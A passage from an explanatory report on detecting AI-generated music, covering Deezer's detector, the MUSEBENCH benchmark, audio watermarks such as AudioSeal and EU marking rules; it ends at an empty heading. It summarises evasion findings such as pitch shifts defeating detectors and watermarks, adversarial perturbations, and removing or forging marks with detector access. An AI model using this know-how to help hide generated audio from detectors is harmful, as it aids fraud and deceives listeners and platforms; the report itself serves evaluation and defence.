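Training the old method on altered tracks helped, but it still missed about 40% of them and got noticeably worse on unaltered music. When the speed can vary, a given peak can fall almost anywhere, and no fixed set of weights works for every position. The new method kept nearly all of its accuracy on both altered and unaltered tracks.

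The 0.732 score is the better test of the idea, because that version of the detector was not trained on tracks with altered speed. It caught about 58% of the altered AI tracks, and 99.3% of the tracks it flagged were AI-made. The design can handle changes of speed without being trained on them, but its scores still fall. Training on altered tracks lets it catch most of the AI tracks it would otherwise miss.

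The extra tolerance may cause more false alarms, because a human track can now match the template at any shift. If half the test tracks were human, as in the full dataset, the published figures imply that the new detector wrongly flagged about 0.1% of unaltered human tracks when trained on unaltered music, and about 0.5% when trained on altered music. On human tracks with a changed speed, the rate was about 1.1%. These estimates are rough because they come from rounded numbers, but an operator would want to measure the effect before adopting the new design.

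### How a low F1 can go with a high AUC

Pitch shifting makes a track sound higher or lower without changing its duration. The software usually stretches the track in time, then resamples it to restore its original length. Stretching leaves the peaks in place but alters their strength, which the sliding template cannot undo. Resampling moves the peaks just as a change of speed does, and the template can follow them.

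On pitch-shifted tracks from Suno v5, the new detector's F1 was only 0.279, though its AUC was 0.963. Both can hold because F1 depends on the threshold and AUC does not. Take ten invented tracks after pitch shifting:

- AI-made tracks: 0.60, 0.30, 0.20, 0.15, 0.08
- human-made tracks: 0.10, 0.05, 0.03, 0.02, 0.01

At a threshold of 0.5, the detector flags one of the five AI tracks and no human tracks, so precision is 1, recall is 0.2 and F1 is 0.33. Pitch shifting has lowered the AI tracks' scores, but they mostly remain above the human tracks' scores. The AI track scores higher in 24 of the 25 possible pairs of one AI and one human track, so AUC is 0.96. A threshold of 0.12 would catch four of the five AI tracks, still without flagging any human tracks, and raise F1 to 0.89.

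The real figures follow the same pattern. They imply that the detector caught about 16% of the pitch-shifted AI tracks, while 98.7% of the tracks it flagged were AI-made. Dugelay and colleagues suggest adjusting the threshold or training on pitch-shifted music.

A lower threshold would have to apply to every upload, though, since the operator doesn't know which tracks someone has shifted. A service that can tolerate only one false accusation in 10,000 also needs to know how many AI tracks score higher than nearly all human ones. AUC doesn't measure that, so a detector with an AUC of 0.963 could do well or badly at such a strict threshold.

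F1 alone is also misleading for Udio. Under pitch shifting, the detector's F1 was 0.707, much higher than for Suno v5, but its AUC was only 0.811 and its precision 0.767. If half the tracks were human-made, it wrongly flagged about one in five of them. The Udio recordings have a lower sampling rate, so the detector had to use frequencies between 1,000 and 7,000 hertz, where the music itself may interfere more.

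### Other edits and new generators

Dugelay and colleagues designed their detector to resist one kind of edit. They did not test it on equalisation, MP3-style compression, changes in loudness range or adversarial examples computed against the detector itself. An edit that moved different frequency bands by different amounts would change the pattern's shape even on a logarithmic axis, so sliding the template would no longer be enough.

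New generators are a bigger problem. The template has to come from examples, and the researchers trained only on Suno v3.5, Suno v5 and one version of Udio. They say the detector does not generalise to other generators. A track from a new generator has its peaks in an unfamiliar arrangement, so the detector will label it "human" by default and let it through. However, retraining takes less than five minutes on an ordinary graphics card once someone has prepared the data.

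The company that runs a detector must therefore keep collecting examples. In their January 2025 paper, Afchar and colleagues compared the task to updating antivirus software, because there will always be another edit or generator that the developers have not seen. Deezer's chief executive, Alexis Lanternier, says in Value the Markets' *Music streaming service Deezer adds AI song tags in fight against fraud* that his staff keep generating songs with the same tools that uploaders use. He adds that the patterns change constantly, "so you have to update your tool every day."

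### What is not known about the live system

Outsiders cannot tell from these experiments how Deezer's live detector responds to a sped-up track. Afchar, Meseguer-Brocal and colleagues (2025) write in the note accompanying their published code, *AI-Music Detection*, that the 2025 method is one component of the live tool, which has several other layers and may give significantly different results. Deezer's two patent applications each cover a different detection method. The company has not announced whether it uses the July 2026 redesign.

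Deezer puts the live detector's accuracy at 99.8%. It estimates that the tool misses about two in every 1,000 AI tracks and wrongly flags fewer than one in 10,000 human ones. The company also reports progress in detecting music from generators it has no training examples from. It has not published the test behind these figures, so it is unclear whether the test included altered tracks or music from such generators.

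That matters most when estimating how many AI tracks the detector misses. A service cannot count the misses among its own uploads, so it has to estimate the rate from tracks whose origin it already knows, and those are likely to come from generators its staff have already studied. Banks that reported no fraud through voice ID likewise could not count the fraud they had missed.

### How many human tracks would it flag?

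Even a small false positive rate affects many people at Deezer's volume. On a day when 90,000 AI tracks make up half of the uploads, the other 90,000 are human-made. The table shows how many of those human-made tracks the detector would flag at three different rates. The 1% rate is illustrative, not an estimate of how Deezer's system performs.

| False positive rate | Human tracks flagged per day | Per year |
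|---|---|---|
| 1% (illustrative) | 900 | 328,500 |
| 0.1% (illustrative) | 90 | 32,850 |
| 0.01% (the most that Deezer estimates) | 9 | 3,285 |

With a 1% false-positive rate, only about one flag in 100 would be wrong, because so many of the uploads are AI-made. In the earlier call-centre example, most flags were wrong because fakes were rare. Even with 99% of its labels correct, Deezer could mislabel the work of hundreds of musicians every day.

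Deezer applies the label to whole albums to reduce errors further. How much this helps depends on how the company combines the results for individual tracks, which it has not explained. Suppose an album has ten human-made tracks and the detector wrongly flags each with an independent probability of 1%. Nearly 10% of such albums would get the label if one flagged track were enough, but almost none would if more than half the tracks had to be flagged.

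But errors on one album are unlikely to be independent. If a musician's recording software leaves peaks that resemble a generator's, it probably leaves them on every track. Many releases also have too few tracks for the rule to help much. Deezer's totals work out to about three detected tracks per tagged album, and a single has only one.

### The case for human review

Dugelay and colleagues argue that a false positive is worse than a miss because it can cause a musician "irreparable financial and reputational harm". They want services to treat the score as one piece of evidence for a human reviewer, not as sufficient grounds for automatic enforcement. But Deezer says it automatically excludes flagged tracks from recommendations, and in its July 2026 announcement it mentions neither a human check beforehand nor a way to appeal.

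Reviewing every detection would be impractical. At five minutes each, 90,000 tracks a day would occupy more than 900 people full-time. A service could instead review borderline scores, disputed labels and the most consequential decisions, such as removing a track or withholding money.

Reviewers would need to do more than listen, because 97% of participants in a blind test that Deezer commissioned in 2025 could not tell AI-generated songs from a human-made one. With this detector, a reviewer can also see which peaks matched the template and how far the detector had to shift it. If the detector estimates that someone sped up a track by 25%, the reviewer can slow it down again and check whether the peaks return to the expected frequencies. A musician can also contest this evidence more easily than a score alone from a large neural network, for instance by supplying the original recordings.

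Some tracks are only partly made with AI, so neither label fits them. A singer may record her own voice over an AI-generated backing, or use an AI tool only to finish the mix. Dugelay and colleagues warn that a yes-or-no detector could penalise such work unfairly, and ask services to specify which uses of AI they flag. Deezer currently labels only music it considers fully AI-generated. In its November 2026 survey of 9,000 people in eight countries, 80% wanted labels on AI-assisted music as well.

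## MUSEBENCH: eleven AI-music detectors under altered audio

Other AI-music detectors rely on quite different features of the audio from Deezer's published method. In *MUSEBENCH*, Liu and colleagues compare eleven detectors on the same tracks. All had serious weaknesses, but the weaknesses differed. Changes of pitch and speed defeated Deezer's method, and adversarial changes defeated two others. The network that caught AI music most reliably also labelled most human music from an unfamiliar collection as AI-made.

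### How the benchmark works

The benchmark contains 361,166 tracks, or about 5,300 hours of audio. Nearly 20,000 are human-made songs and instrumentals from two public collections, and 179,224 come from ten generators: seven open models, Google DeepMind's Lyria RealTime, Suno and Udio. The rest are altered AI tracks, human recordings that an AI model remixed, and a separate collection of human music for measuring false alarms.

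If the AI tracks were mostly techno and the human ones mostly folk, a detector could do well by recognising techno. To prevent this, the researchers had a program describe each human track and used the descriptions as prompts for eight of the generators. They took the Suno and Udio songs from an older dataset, and none of the Suno songs came from a version later than v3.5. The results therefore don't cover Suno v5, which Deezer's researchers used in their July 2026 tests.

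Liu and colleagues trained nine research detectors on the benchmark's own music. M5 and RawNet2 take the raw waveform, and the RawNet2 design was also a baseline in ASVspoof 5. Five other neural networks (AST, ResNet18, ConvNeXt, ViT and SpecTTTra) take spectrograms. The other two, Deezer's published method and an older classifier called Q-SVM, use hand-designed features. The researchers also bought access to two commercial detectors, Ircam Amplify and Resemble AI, whose internals they could not see. Resemble AI's detector is mainly for fake speech, but the company also offers it for music.

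The alterations were three kinds of compression, equalisation, a combined change of pitch and speed, loudness normalisation, random noise and adversarial perturbation. The researchers applied them only to AI tracks held back for testing.

### Which alterations hid AI tracks

The table shows false negative rates for seven of the detectors.

| Detector | Clean | MP3 | Pitch and speed | Random noise | Adversarial |
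|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deezer's published method | 2.8% | 12.3% | 93.6% | 19.6% | 26.4% |
| M5 (waveform) | 1.4% | 15.2% | 26.2% | 2.1% | 92.4% |
| RawNet2 (waveform) | 3.8% | 6.0% | 5.3% | 3.7% | 88.1% |
| AST (spectrogram) | 0.0% | 24.9% | 4.2% | 0.0% | 9.2% |
| ResNet18 (spectrogram) | 0.0% | 0.9% | 11.3% | 5.2% | 11.1% |
| Ircam Amplify | 28.9% | 63.6% | 42.1% | 46.2% | 79.4% |
| Resemble AI | 35.3% | 27.7% | 29.8% | 32.1% | 39.3% |

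Deezer's method coped well with equalisation and loudness normalisation, missing about 6% and 5% of tracks respectively. It failed badly after changes to pitch and speed. Dugelay and colleagues set out to fix this weakness, but the benchmark tested the older version.

AST did well on everything except MP3 compression, the most ordinary alteration. To find out what each network relied on, Liu and colleagues removed one narrow band of frequencies at a time. Each network depended heavily on a few bands, which differed between designs even though all the networks had trained on the same music. For instrumental tracks, AST relied partly on very high frequencies, which MP3 compression tends to remove. That can't fully explain AST's weakness on MP3s, because ResNet18 relied on the same frequency region and missed only 0.9% of them.

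Whether some misses count as errors depends on how AI music is defined. The AI-remixed human recordings are real performances that a generator reworked following suggestions from professional musicians. ResNet18 flagged all of them, while Deezer's method missed 36.8% and Ircam Amplify 39.6%. The benchmark counts a "human" label on these tracks as an error, but a service that labels only fully AI-generated music might prefer it.

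### How far the adversarial changes transferred

Liu and colleagues computed the adversarial changes using the internals of M5 and RawNet2, so the attack was white-box for those two networks. Both missed around nine in ten adversarially altered tracks. They missed only 2.1% and 3.7% of tracks with random noise, even though the noise was louder than the adversarial changes.

For the other detectors, it was a transfer attack. The five spectrogram networks missed between 9.2% and 11.7% of the altered tracks, compared with at most 0.5% of clean ones. The attack may have transferred weakly because changes that exploit how M5 and RawNet2 combine individual samples barely alter a spectrogram, or because they affect bands that the spectrogram networks largely ignore.

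The benchmark includes no attack computed against a spectrogram network, so these results do not show that such networks resist adversarial attacks in general. Such an attack would probably succeed much more often against its own target, as the attacks computed against M5 and RawNet2 did. It might also transfer well to the other four spectrogram networks, which take similar input.

Ircam Amplify missed 79.4% of the adversarial tracks, although the researchers knew nothing about its design. One possible reason is that the detector resembles the networks they attacked. IRCAM, the French research institute from which the company grew, says the product analyses "the raw waveform", but this may only mean that it works from the audio, since the same passage stresses that it needs no metadata or tags. Ircam Amplify also missed 46.2% of the tracks with random noise, so part of the effect may be a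 general sensitivity to added sound.

### Clean errors and errors under attack

A miss rate of 79.4% looks a little better than M5's 92.4%, but the two detectors started from very different places. M5 missed almost nothing on clean audio, while Ircam Amplify already missed 28.9%. A fairer measure of the attack is the share of previously detectable tracks that it hid:

share hidden = (miss rate after − miss rate before) ÷ (1 − miss rate before).

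This share is 92% for M5 and 71% for Ircam Amplify. By the same calculation, MP3 compression caused Ircam Amplify to miss about 49% of the tracks it would otherwise have caught. The formula assumes that the clean and altered samples are otherwise alike and that no alteration makes a missed track detectable.

For Resemble AI, the share hidden by the adversarial changes is only 6%, the lowest of the seven detectors in the table, but this doesn't show that it is robust. On clean audio, it flagged 70.8% of human tracks and 64.7% of AI tracks. A detector that flagged every track would miss no AI tracks under any attack.

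The clean false positive rate is therefore as important as the clean miss rate. Ircam Amplify wrongly flagged 9.0% of human tracks. Liu and colleagues call the detector conservative and cite its 98.6% precision, but that figure matches a mix of nine AI tracks for every human one, as in the main benchmark. If half the tracks were human, the same error rates would give a precision of about 89%, so about one flag in nine would be wrong.

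### How much the commercial results show

The commercial tests were small because the researchers had to pay for access. They used 1,990 human tracks and 4,500 AI tracks for the clean test, but only 300 tracks for each alteration. With 300 randomly chosen tracks, a measured rate of 63.6% could be off by five or six percentage points.

The mix of generators may matter more. Ircam Amplify missed none of the 250 clean Suno tracks, but 93.2% of those from Riffusion and 79.2% of those from Lyria RealTime. Those two generators account for about two-thirds of all its misses on clean audio. If the 300-track samples contained a larger share of music from either, the miss rate would have risen even without any alteration. This could explain why the detector missed 41.9% of tracks after loudness normalisation, a mild change, but only 26.2% after AAC compression. Even if it would have missed 41.9% of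 the sampled tracks unaltered, it missed many more after MP3 compression and the adversarial changes.

Resemble AI had the opposite problem, missing 85.2% of tracks from Suno and 77.2% of those from Udio, the generators ordinary uploaders are most likely to use.

MUSEBENCH also used a threshold of 0.5 for Ircam Amplify. A customer could choose a higher one to reduce false alarms or a lower one to catch more AI tracks, but the published results don't show how well either would work. Resemble AI returned only a label, so there was no threshold to adjust.

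The comparison with the research detectors is also uneven, because Liu and colleagues trained the nine on music from the same sources as the test tracks but used the commercial products as sold. They therefore describe the products as reference points. This advantage can be large. In *Perspectives on AI and Music*, Cros Vila and colleagues (2025) report that SpecTTTra, as its developers had released it, labelled 75.3% of the study's Udio tracks as human. After training on MUSEBENCH, the same design missed 0.3% of that benchmark's Udio tracks, though the two sets of tracks differed.

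IRCAM says its detector is 99% accurate with less than 1% false positives, and that streaming platforms, distributors and labels use it. The page that gives these figures doesn't describe the test behind them. A test of mostly clean Suno tracks could produce a high score, and IRCAM may have improved the detector since Liu and colleagues used it.

*The AI music arms race* reports results much closer to IRCAM's claims than MUSEBENCH does. Cros Vila and her colleagues collected songs that Suno and Udio users released in 2024. Ircam Amplify had an F1 of 0.988 on this AI music, but wrongly flagged 4.7% of the human tracks. At that rate, it would wrongly flag 4,230 tracks on a day with 90,000 human uploads, as in the Deezer example.

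Its performance also depended on familiar generators and unedited files. It caught only 6% of tracks from Boomy, another music platform, while the best detector Cros Vila's team built caught 24%. According to the article's abstract, the commercial product is "easily fooled" by resampling alone. Cros Vila suspects that the detectors learned incidental features of the files rather than anything essential to AI music. MUSEBENCH did not test resampling separately.

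About a month after her team submitted the article, Ircam Amplify announced that it could detect Boomy. Within weeks, it made similar announcements about Riffusion and another generator, Sonauto. The Riffusion announcement may concern a newer version than the open 2022 model MUSEBENCH used, so it does not necessarily contradict the 93.2% miss rate MUSEBENCH found. Cyanite, which also sells AI-music detection, is more cautious in its marketing: "No detection system can reliably identify all AI-generated music".

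### Unfamiliar generators and unfamiliar human music

To imitate the arrival of a new generator, Liu and colleagues retrained the nine research detectors ten times, leaving out one generator each time, and tested them on that generator. They then tested the original detectors on 8,672 human tracks from the Free Music Archive, which was not used in training. All the tracks predate 2010, so none could have come from a modern generator.

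| Detector | Highest miss rate on a left-out generator | Human tracks flagged, familiar collections | Human tracks flagged, unfamiliar collection |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 0.9% | 0.0% | 71.6% |
| AST | 7.4% | 0.0% | 20.2% |
| ConvNeXt | 40.1% | 0.2% | 56.5% |
| SpecTTTra | 51.8% | 0.6% | 60.3% |
| M5 | 96.0% | 9.9% | 24.2% |
| Deezer's published method | 97.3% | 2.0% | 5.6% |

ResNet18 made almost no mistakes until the researchers tested it on the unfamiliar human music, where it misclassified more than 70% of the tracks. Six of the nine research detectors were less than 60% accurate on this collection. The researchers did not test the commercial products on it.

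ResNet18 may have learned to recognise the two collections of human music it trained on and to label everything else as AI. That would explain both its success with new generators and its failure with new human music. It would also make the network look robust in the alteration tests, where "AI" was always the right answer because Liu and colleagues altered no human tracks. Their results therefore cannot distinguish real robustness from a tendency to label anything unusual as AI.

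Deezer's method, by contrast, labels a track as human unless it finds familiar peaks, so it rarely flags unfamiliar human music but can miss a new generator almost completely. It missed more than 90% of tracks from three of the ten left-out generators and 61.3% from Udio, but only 0.5% from MAGNeT and 3.4% from MusicGen. Liu and colleagues suggest that detectors may transfer between those two because the generators trained on some of the same music. For this method, a better explanation is that both use Encodec's decoder and so leave similar peaks.

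Combining two detectors with opposite tendencies would force a service to choose between wrongly flagging human tracks and missing AI ones. If it ran Deezer's method and AST and flagged only the tracks that both identified as AI, it would wrongly flag at most 5.6% of the unfamiliar human tracks but miss at least 93.6% of AI tracks with altered pitch and speed. If it flagged every track that either identified as AI, it would miss at most 4.2% of those AI tracks but wrongly flag at least 20.2% of the unfamiliar human ones.

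*MusicDET* (Han, Wang and Gui, 2026) addresses new generators by training a network only on real music. The network learns a reversible transformation that maps the spectrograms of real tracks onto a simple bell-shaped distribution. It then calculates how probable a new track is under that distribution and flags improbable tracks as AI-made. On two public datasets, this worked better than conventional detectors, especially for generators that those detectors had not trained on. But a human recording in an unfamiliar style is also improbable under the learned distribution. If ResNet18 did fail because it treated anything unfamiliar as AI, a detector that does this by design needs testing on a wide range of human music before a service relies on it.

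A longer excerpt also helps. MUSEBENCH normally gave the research detectors ten seconds of each track. With 30 seconds, RawNet2's false positive rate on familiar collections fell from 31.6% to 10.7%, and M5's from 9.9% to 2.3%. A streaming service has the whole track, but a company monitoring television or radio often has only a few seconds of music under speech. *AI-Generated Music Detection in Broadcast Monitoring* (López-Ayala, Cabello and colleagues, 2026) found that F1 scores fell below 60% when the music was short or in the background.

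### Edited human music

A platform also needs to know how often a detector mistakes ordinary edits to human music for signs of AI. Moroşanu, Cecan and colleagues (2026) made this their main test in *Distinguishing AI-Generated Music from Edited Audio as a Hard-Negative Robustness Task*. They collected 933 YouTube videos based on 95 songs, divided equally between AI versions, edited versions and originals, and trained a spectrogram network to tell the AI versions from the edited ones. They kept all versions of a song in the same data split so that the network could not succeed by remembering a song from training.

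The network's balanced accuracy on whole videos, the average of its accuracy on AI-made and edited videos, was 81.1%. This is far below the near-perfect scores that similar networks achieve against clean human music. The published scores imply that it wrongly labelled 12 of 47 edited videos as AI-made, about one in four. Those scores fit a test set of 57 AI and 47 edited videos, but the paper lists 45 and 52.

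Moroşanu and colleagues also report results for ten-second clips, with an F1 of 0.836 for AI clips and 0.720 for edited ones. Most of the gap arises because the test had 1,659 AI clips and only 968 edited ones, although they take it as evidence that edited music is harder to classify. With equal numbers and the same error rates, the F1 scores would be about 0.79 and 0.76. The error rates are more useful than the F1 scores here. The network mislabelled 28% of edited clips as AI and 16% of AI clips as edited.

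The researchers could not always tell whether an upload's creator had used AI tools to edit it, so some of the detector answers counted as errors may be correct. They also used edits as they found them on YouTube, so the results don't show whether compression, speed changes or remixing caused the most errors. The collection contained little classical or purely instrumental music.

Unlike most detectors, their network had trained specifically on edited music, so the false positive rates of Ircam Amplify, Resemble AI and the nine research detectors on edited human tracks could be higher or lower than 28%. Liu and colleagues could measure these rates by applying the same compression, equalisation and pitch changes to the human half of their test.

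## Watermarks and declared labels for AI-generated audio

A service can identify AI-generated audio from marks added on purpose, rather than from traces the generator leaves by accident. The company behind the generator can embed a watermark, an inaudible signal that a matching detector can pick up later, or the uploader can declare the use of AI. A watermark detector doesn't have to be trained on each new generator's traces and rarely flags human recordings, but it can find only AI audio that has been watermarked.

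### How a neural watermark works

*Proactive Detection of Voice Cloning with Localized Watermarking* (San Roman, Fernandez and colleagues, 2024) describes AudioSeal, an openly published watermark from Meta. AudioSeal consists of two neural networks trained together, an embedder and a detector. The embedder takes a recording s and produces a quiet signal δ of the same length, and the marked recording is s + δ. An adversarial example is also a recording plus a small change, but AudioSeal's change helps the detector.

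Training balances two aims. In simplified form, the networks learn to

minimise audibility(δ) + λ × (the detector's errors on edited copies of s + δ and s),

where λ sets how much detection matters compared with sound quality. The ear misses a quiet sound when a louder one occupies the same frequencies at the same moment, so the researchers penalise δ most where the speech would not hide it. To make the mark durable, they edit the audio before the detector receives it, for instance with filters or noise, and choose the edits that cause the most errors more often. They also replace random stretches of marked audio with silence or unmarked sound, which teaches the detector exactly where a mark starts and stops.

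The detector gives every sample a score between 0 and 1. It flags a recording if the average score exceeds a threshold, normally 0.5. An optional 16-bit message can identify which version of a generator made the speech. In a listening test, watermarked speech averaged 77 out of 100, compared with about 80 for the originals.

San Roman and colleagues compared AudioSeal with an ordinary classifier trained to recognise one speech generator. Both separated the generator's output from untouched human recordings without error. The researchers then passed the human recordings through a vocoder, a network that turns a spectrogram into a waveform. The classifier wrongly flagged 11% to 19% of these recordings as generated, while AudioSeal still made no errors. Deezer's published method could make the same mistake as the classifier.

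AudioSeal also survived most ordinary edits.

| Edit | Marked clips detected | Unmarked clips flagged |
|---|---|---|
| None, MP3 or AAC | 100% | 0% |
| 25% faster | 99% | 0% |
| Low-pass filter | 99% | 0% |
| Encodec | 98% | 1% |
| White noise | 86% | 4% |
| High-pass filter | 82% | 60% |

These figures are a little flattering because the researchers chose the best threshold for each edit after seeing the answers.

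SynthID is Google's watermark for AI-generated content, including audio. *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice* (Massin, 2026) lists Apple, ElevenLabs, Kakao, NVIDIA and OpenAI as partners in spreading watermarking tools based on SynthID. The announcement gives no error rates and does not explain how the audio version works, so the evidence below comes from other schemes, most of them open.

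### Who gains from removal and who from forgery

Removing the mark from AI-generated audio lets it pass as human-made. This helps a fraudster using a cloned voice, or an uploader who wants royalties and recommendations for generated tracks.

Forgery adds a watermark to a human recording so that a detector labels it as AI. A politician could circulate a watermarked copy of a damaging recording and dismiss the original as fake. In *AudioMarkBench*, Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024) warn that forgery could also weaken musicians' claims to their own work. On a streaming service, though, a rival can watermark only the copies he uploads himself. To get the musician's own release labelled as AI, he would have to tamper with the file before the distributor delivered it.

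### Which changes destroy a mark

AudioMarkBench was the first systematic test of both watermark removal and forgery. It tested three schemes (AudioSeal, Timbre and WavMark) under 15 types of change, with thresholds that kept both error rates below 1% on unaltered audio. Time stretching, filtering and echo had little effect. Three codecs (Encodec, SoundStream and Opus) caused very high miss rates while the audio still sounded good. Opus is widely used, so ordinary compression can remove a mark without an attack.

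The Encodec result differs from the 98% that AudioSeal's developers reported, probably in large part because AudioMarkBench fixed its thresholds in advance and compressed the audio at several strengths, some severe.

Forging a mark was harder than removing one. Ordinary edits almost never created a false mark, and the one exception was an edit that also damaged the sound. But with white-box access, the researchers could remove and forge marks in all three schemes without ruining the audio. Added noise hid marks more often in women's voices than in men's.

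Wen, Innuganti and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, ran a larger test of removal on speech and singing, using nine watermarking schemes and 22 types of change to the audio. They measured the share of the hidden message's bits that the detector recovered correctly, where 50% is no better than guessing.

| Type of change | Share of message bits recovered |
|---|---|
| Pitch shift | Below 60% for every scheme |
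| Time stretch | Below 50% for most; above 80% for Timbre, WavMark and Patchwork |
| Noise, MP3, resampling | At least 70% for AudioSeal, Timbre, RobustDNN and FSVC |
| High-pass filter | Above 80% for most |
| Low-pass filter | Below 60% for many; above 80% for AudioSeal, Timbre, FSVC and Norm-space |
| Playing aloud and re-recording at 0.5 metres | About 50% for all except WavMark and Timbre |
| Voice conversion | About 50% for all seven schemes tested |

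None of the nine watermarking schemes survived every test. Pitch shifting was the most damaging ordinary edit, and it also makes Deezer's detector less reliable. A pitch shift alone could therefore get audio past a service that uses both checks.

AudioSeal scores the presence of a mark separately from the message, so it may still recognise marked audio after the message has become unreadable. The re-recording results are based on only five samples per scheme. *Audio Pirates* (2026), a study of watermark removal from speech, music and environmental sound, uses a measure more useful to an operator, the share of marked clips detected at a threshold that flags 1% of unmarked ones.

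For schemes that do rely on the message, the threshold determines how often an unmarked recording matches by chance. AudioMarkBench included a version of AudioSeal that required at least 14 of 16 bits to match. Of the 65,536 possible messages, 137 meet that threshold for any given message, so an unmarked recording that produced random bits would be wrongly flagged about 0.2% of the time. On a day with 90,000 uploads of human-made recordings, that would be nearly 190 false flags.

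Attackers who study a particular scheme may do better than these tests suggest. *How Fragile Is Your Watermark?* (2026) criticises both benchmarks for applying the same changes to every scheme, and matches its attacks to each scheme's weaknesses. *Yours or Mine?* (2025) reports nearly 100% success at overwriting a genuine mark with a forged one, which makes the original undetectable. A service that accepted the forged mark would still label the audio as AI-generated but might attribute it to the wrong company.

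After testing attacks on AudioSeal, San Roman and colleagues advise operators to keep the detector's weights secret. An attacker with the weights raised the detector's error rate by around 80% while the speech still sounded good, whereas attackers without them had to degrade the audio badly. AudioMarkBench tested publicly available models, including AudioSeal, so attackers can already get the weights used by any company that adopts the public version unchanged. To keep its weights secret, a company would have to train its own model.

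### Audio that never had a mark

Watermark detection can't identify AI-generated audio that was never marked, and Wen and colleagues doubt that every generator's developer will agree to add a watermark. Users of open models may also be able to turn watermarking off. *The Watermark Shortcut* (2026) notes that Resemble AI's open-source speech generator Chatterbox marks every clip by default. However, people who run open-source software on their own computers can change what it does. AudioSeal adds its mark in a separate step after generation, which these users can skip.

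A watermark would also have done little to stop the BBC reporter who played her cloned voice to two banks through a tablet speaker. Even if the cloning program had watermarked the speech, the watermark would have had to survive the speaker, the room and the phone line.

Watermarks can make other detectors worse. If most of the fake speech in a detector's training data carries a watermark, the detector may learn to recognise the watermark instead of signs of synthesis, much as earlier detectors learned to rely on silences. *The Watermark Shortcut* describes how an attacker can exploit this by adding a watermark to real speech to make it look fake, or by removing one from cloned speech to make it look real. A detector trained on unwatermarked audio resisted both attacks and performed better on unfamiliar speech.

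Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Audio Watermarking on Audio Anti-Spoofing Countermeasures*, found that anti-spoofing detectors' error rates rose as watermarking became denser. They propose a training method that adapts detectors to watermarked audio while preserving what they learned from unmarked audio. *On the Robustness of Audio Deepfake Detection under Audio Watermarking* (2026) reports the problem particularly in detectors built on foundation models, the type that did best in ASVspoof 5.

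### What Spotify, Apple Music and YouTube rely on

Spotify and Apple Music base their AI labels on what suppliers declare, not on anything in the audio. Record labels and distributors supply Spotify's AI credits, which appear in a song's credits on mobile. According to Music Business Worldwide's *Spotify to show AI tags in Song Credits*, the beta began with users of the distributor DistroKid. The credits follow a standard from DDEX, a music-industry body that sets formats for exchanging data. Spotify's *Fighting Impersonation, Spam, and Deception* argues against forcing every song into "is AI" or "not AI", because musicians may use AI for only some parts of a production.

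A credit can distinguish the AI-generated parts of a song from the human ones better than a watermark can. AudioSeal can locate a watermarked second within a ten-second clip, but if a singer records her own voice over a watermarked backing track, the watermark runs through the whole song.

Apple announced its Transparency Tags in March 2026. They cover artwork, sound recordings, compositions and music videos, according to PPC Land's *Apple Music's new AI tags put the honesty burden on labels*. Music Business Worldwide reported that Apple would eventually require the tags, but AppleInsider's *AI content in Apple Music can now be labeled* found that distributors did not have to use them at launch. Engadget's *Apple Music can now flag AI content* found no apparent way to enforce the tags and contrasted Apple with Deezer and Bandcamp, which run their own detection whether or not the distributor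 declares anything.

Google owns YouTube, so YouTube has an obvious way to get access to SynthID. But Massin's announcement does not mention YouTube or commit it to checking uploaded music for the watermark.

The law firm Venable (2026) argues that labelling by individual platforms is not enough, because terms such as "AI-assisted" and "AI-generated" need to mean the same thing to the software maker, the distributor and the streaming service.

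### The EU's marking duty

Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act, reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 50*, requires companies that provide generators to make synthetic audio, images, video and text detectable as AI-made through a machine-readable mark. The marking must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable "as far as this is technically feasible". Tools that only assist with standard editing are exempt. The article does not require streaming services to look for the marks.

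The duty took effect on 2 August 2026 for new systems. Systems already on the market had until 2 December, according to the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*. Content generated before August can stay unmarked, according to *Time Running Out as AI Transparency Guidelines Published* by the law firm William Fry. Another law firm, Faegre Drinker (2026), puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

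A voluntary code of practice sets out one way to comply. IPTC (2026), a standards body for news media, describes the code's two main layers as an imperceptible watermark and a digitally signed record of whether AI made or altered the content. The provider signs the record with a secret key, and anyone can use the matching public key to check that nobody has changed it. IPTC considers C2PA, an industry format for such provenance records, the only technology that meets the code's description. The signature makes the record hard to fake but does not stop someone from deleting it. The watermark is meant to remain when the record is gone.

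Signatories must also offer the public a free way to check for their marks. This makes the marks more useful, but it also lets attackers test their attempts to remove them. In AudioMarkBench, attackers who could query a detector thousands of times removed marks while keeping the audio quality high, at least for the weaker schemes. They mostly failed when they had few queries. Providers therefore have good reason to cap the number of checks per user.

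Checking a file with every company's detector would also increase false alarms. If a service ran 50 detectors and each wrongly flagged 0.1% of human tracks, independently of the others, together they would wrongly flag nearly 5%. Signatories to the code have until 2 February 2027 to adopt a shared way of directing a file to the right detector.

By 18 November 2026, 103 organisations had signed the code's section for providers, including Google, Meta, OpenAI and Resemble AI. The music generators Suno and Udio are not on the European Commission's list, and neither is ElevenLabs. Companies that do not sign must still comply with the law, and must show regulators that their own methods are adequate.

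### Ordinary uploaders and determined evaders

San Roman and colleagues argue for marking audio at the source because the accidental differences between real and synthetic audio will shrink as generators improve, and a deliberate mark does not depend on those differences. Wen and colleagues reply that watermarks protect intellectual property poorly in the long term, because once attackers learn to remove a mark, nobody can patch it in recordings already in circulation.

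Both can be right, because uploaders differ in how hard they try to hide their use of AI. On a hypothetical day, a service receives 50,000 human tracks and 50,000 AI tracks. If 90% of the AI tracks come from generators that mark their output, and 95% of those marks survive, the service would identify 42,750 AI tracks without guessing from the sound. The other 7,250 would make up about one in eight of the tracks without a detectable mark, so a missing mark would not prove that a human made the music.

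Those 7,250 tracks would include all those from people who had deliberately chosen an unmarked generator or removed a mark, so they would not be a random sample. Fraudsters who use bots to stream AI tracks have the most reason to avoid a label, so marking could identify most AI music and still miss much of the fraud. A bank would gain less from marking, because nearly everyone who calls with a clone of a customer's voice is trying to deceive it.

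## The Maryland attack on AudioTag and YouTube's Content ID

Copyright matching systems compare each upload with a library of known recordings, so they don't rely on watermarks or the uploader's honesty. To escape detection, an uploader has to alter a song enough that the system no longer matches it, while people still recognise it. In 2019, Saadatpanah and colleagues did this to two services whose workings are secret, AudioTag (a free website that identifies songs) and Content ID (which YouTube uses to find copies of protected recordings). AudioTag failed to match songs after changes that were hard to hear, while Content ID failed only after plainly audible changes.

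### How peak-based fingerprinting works

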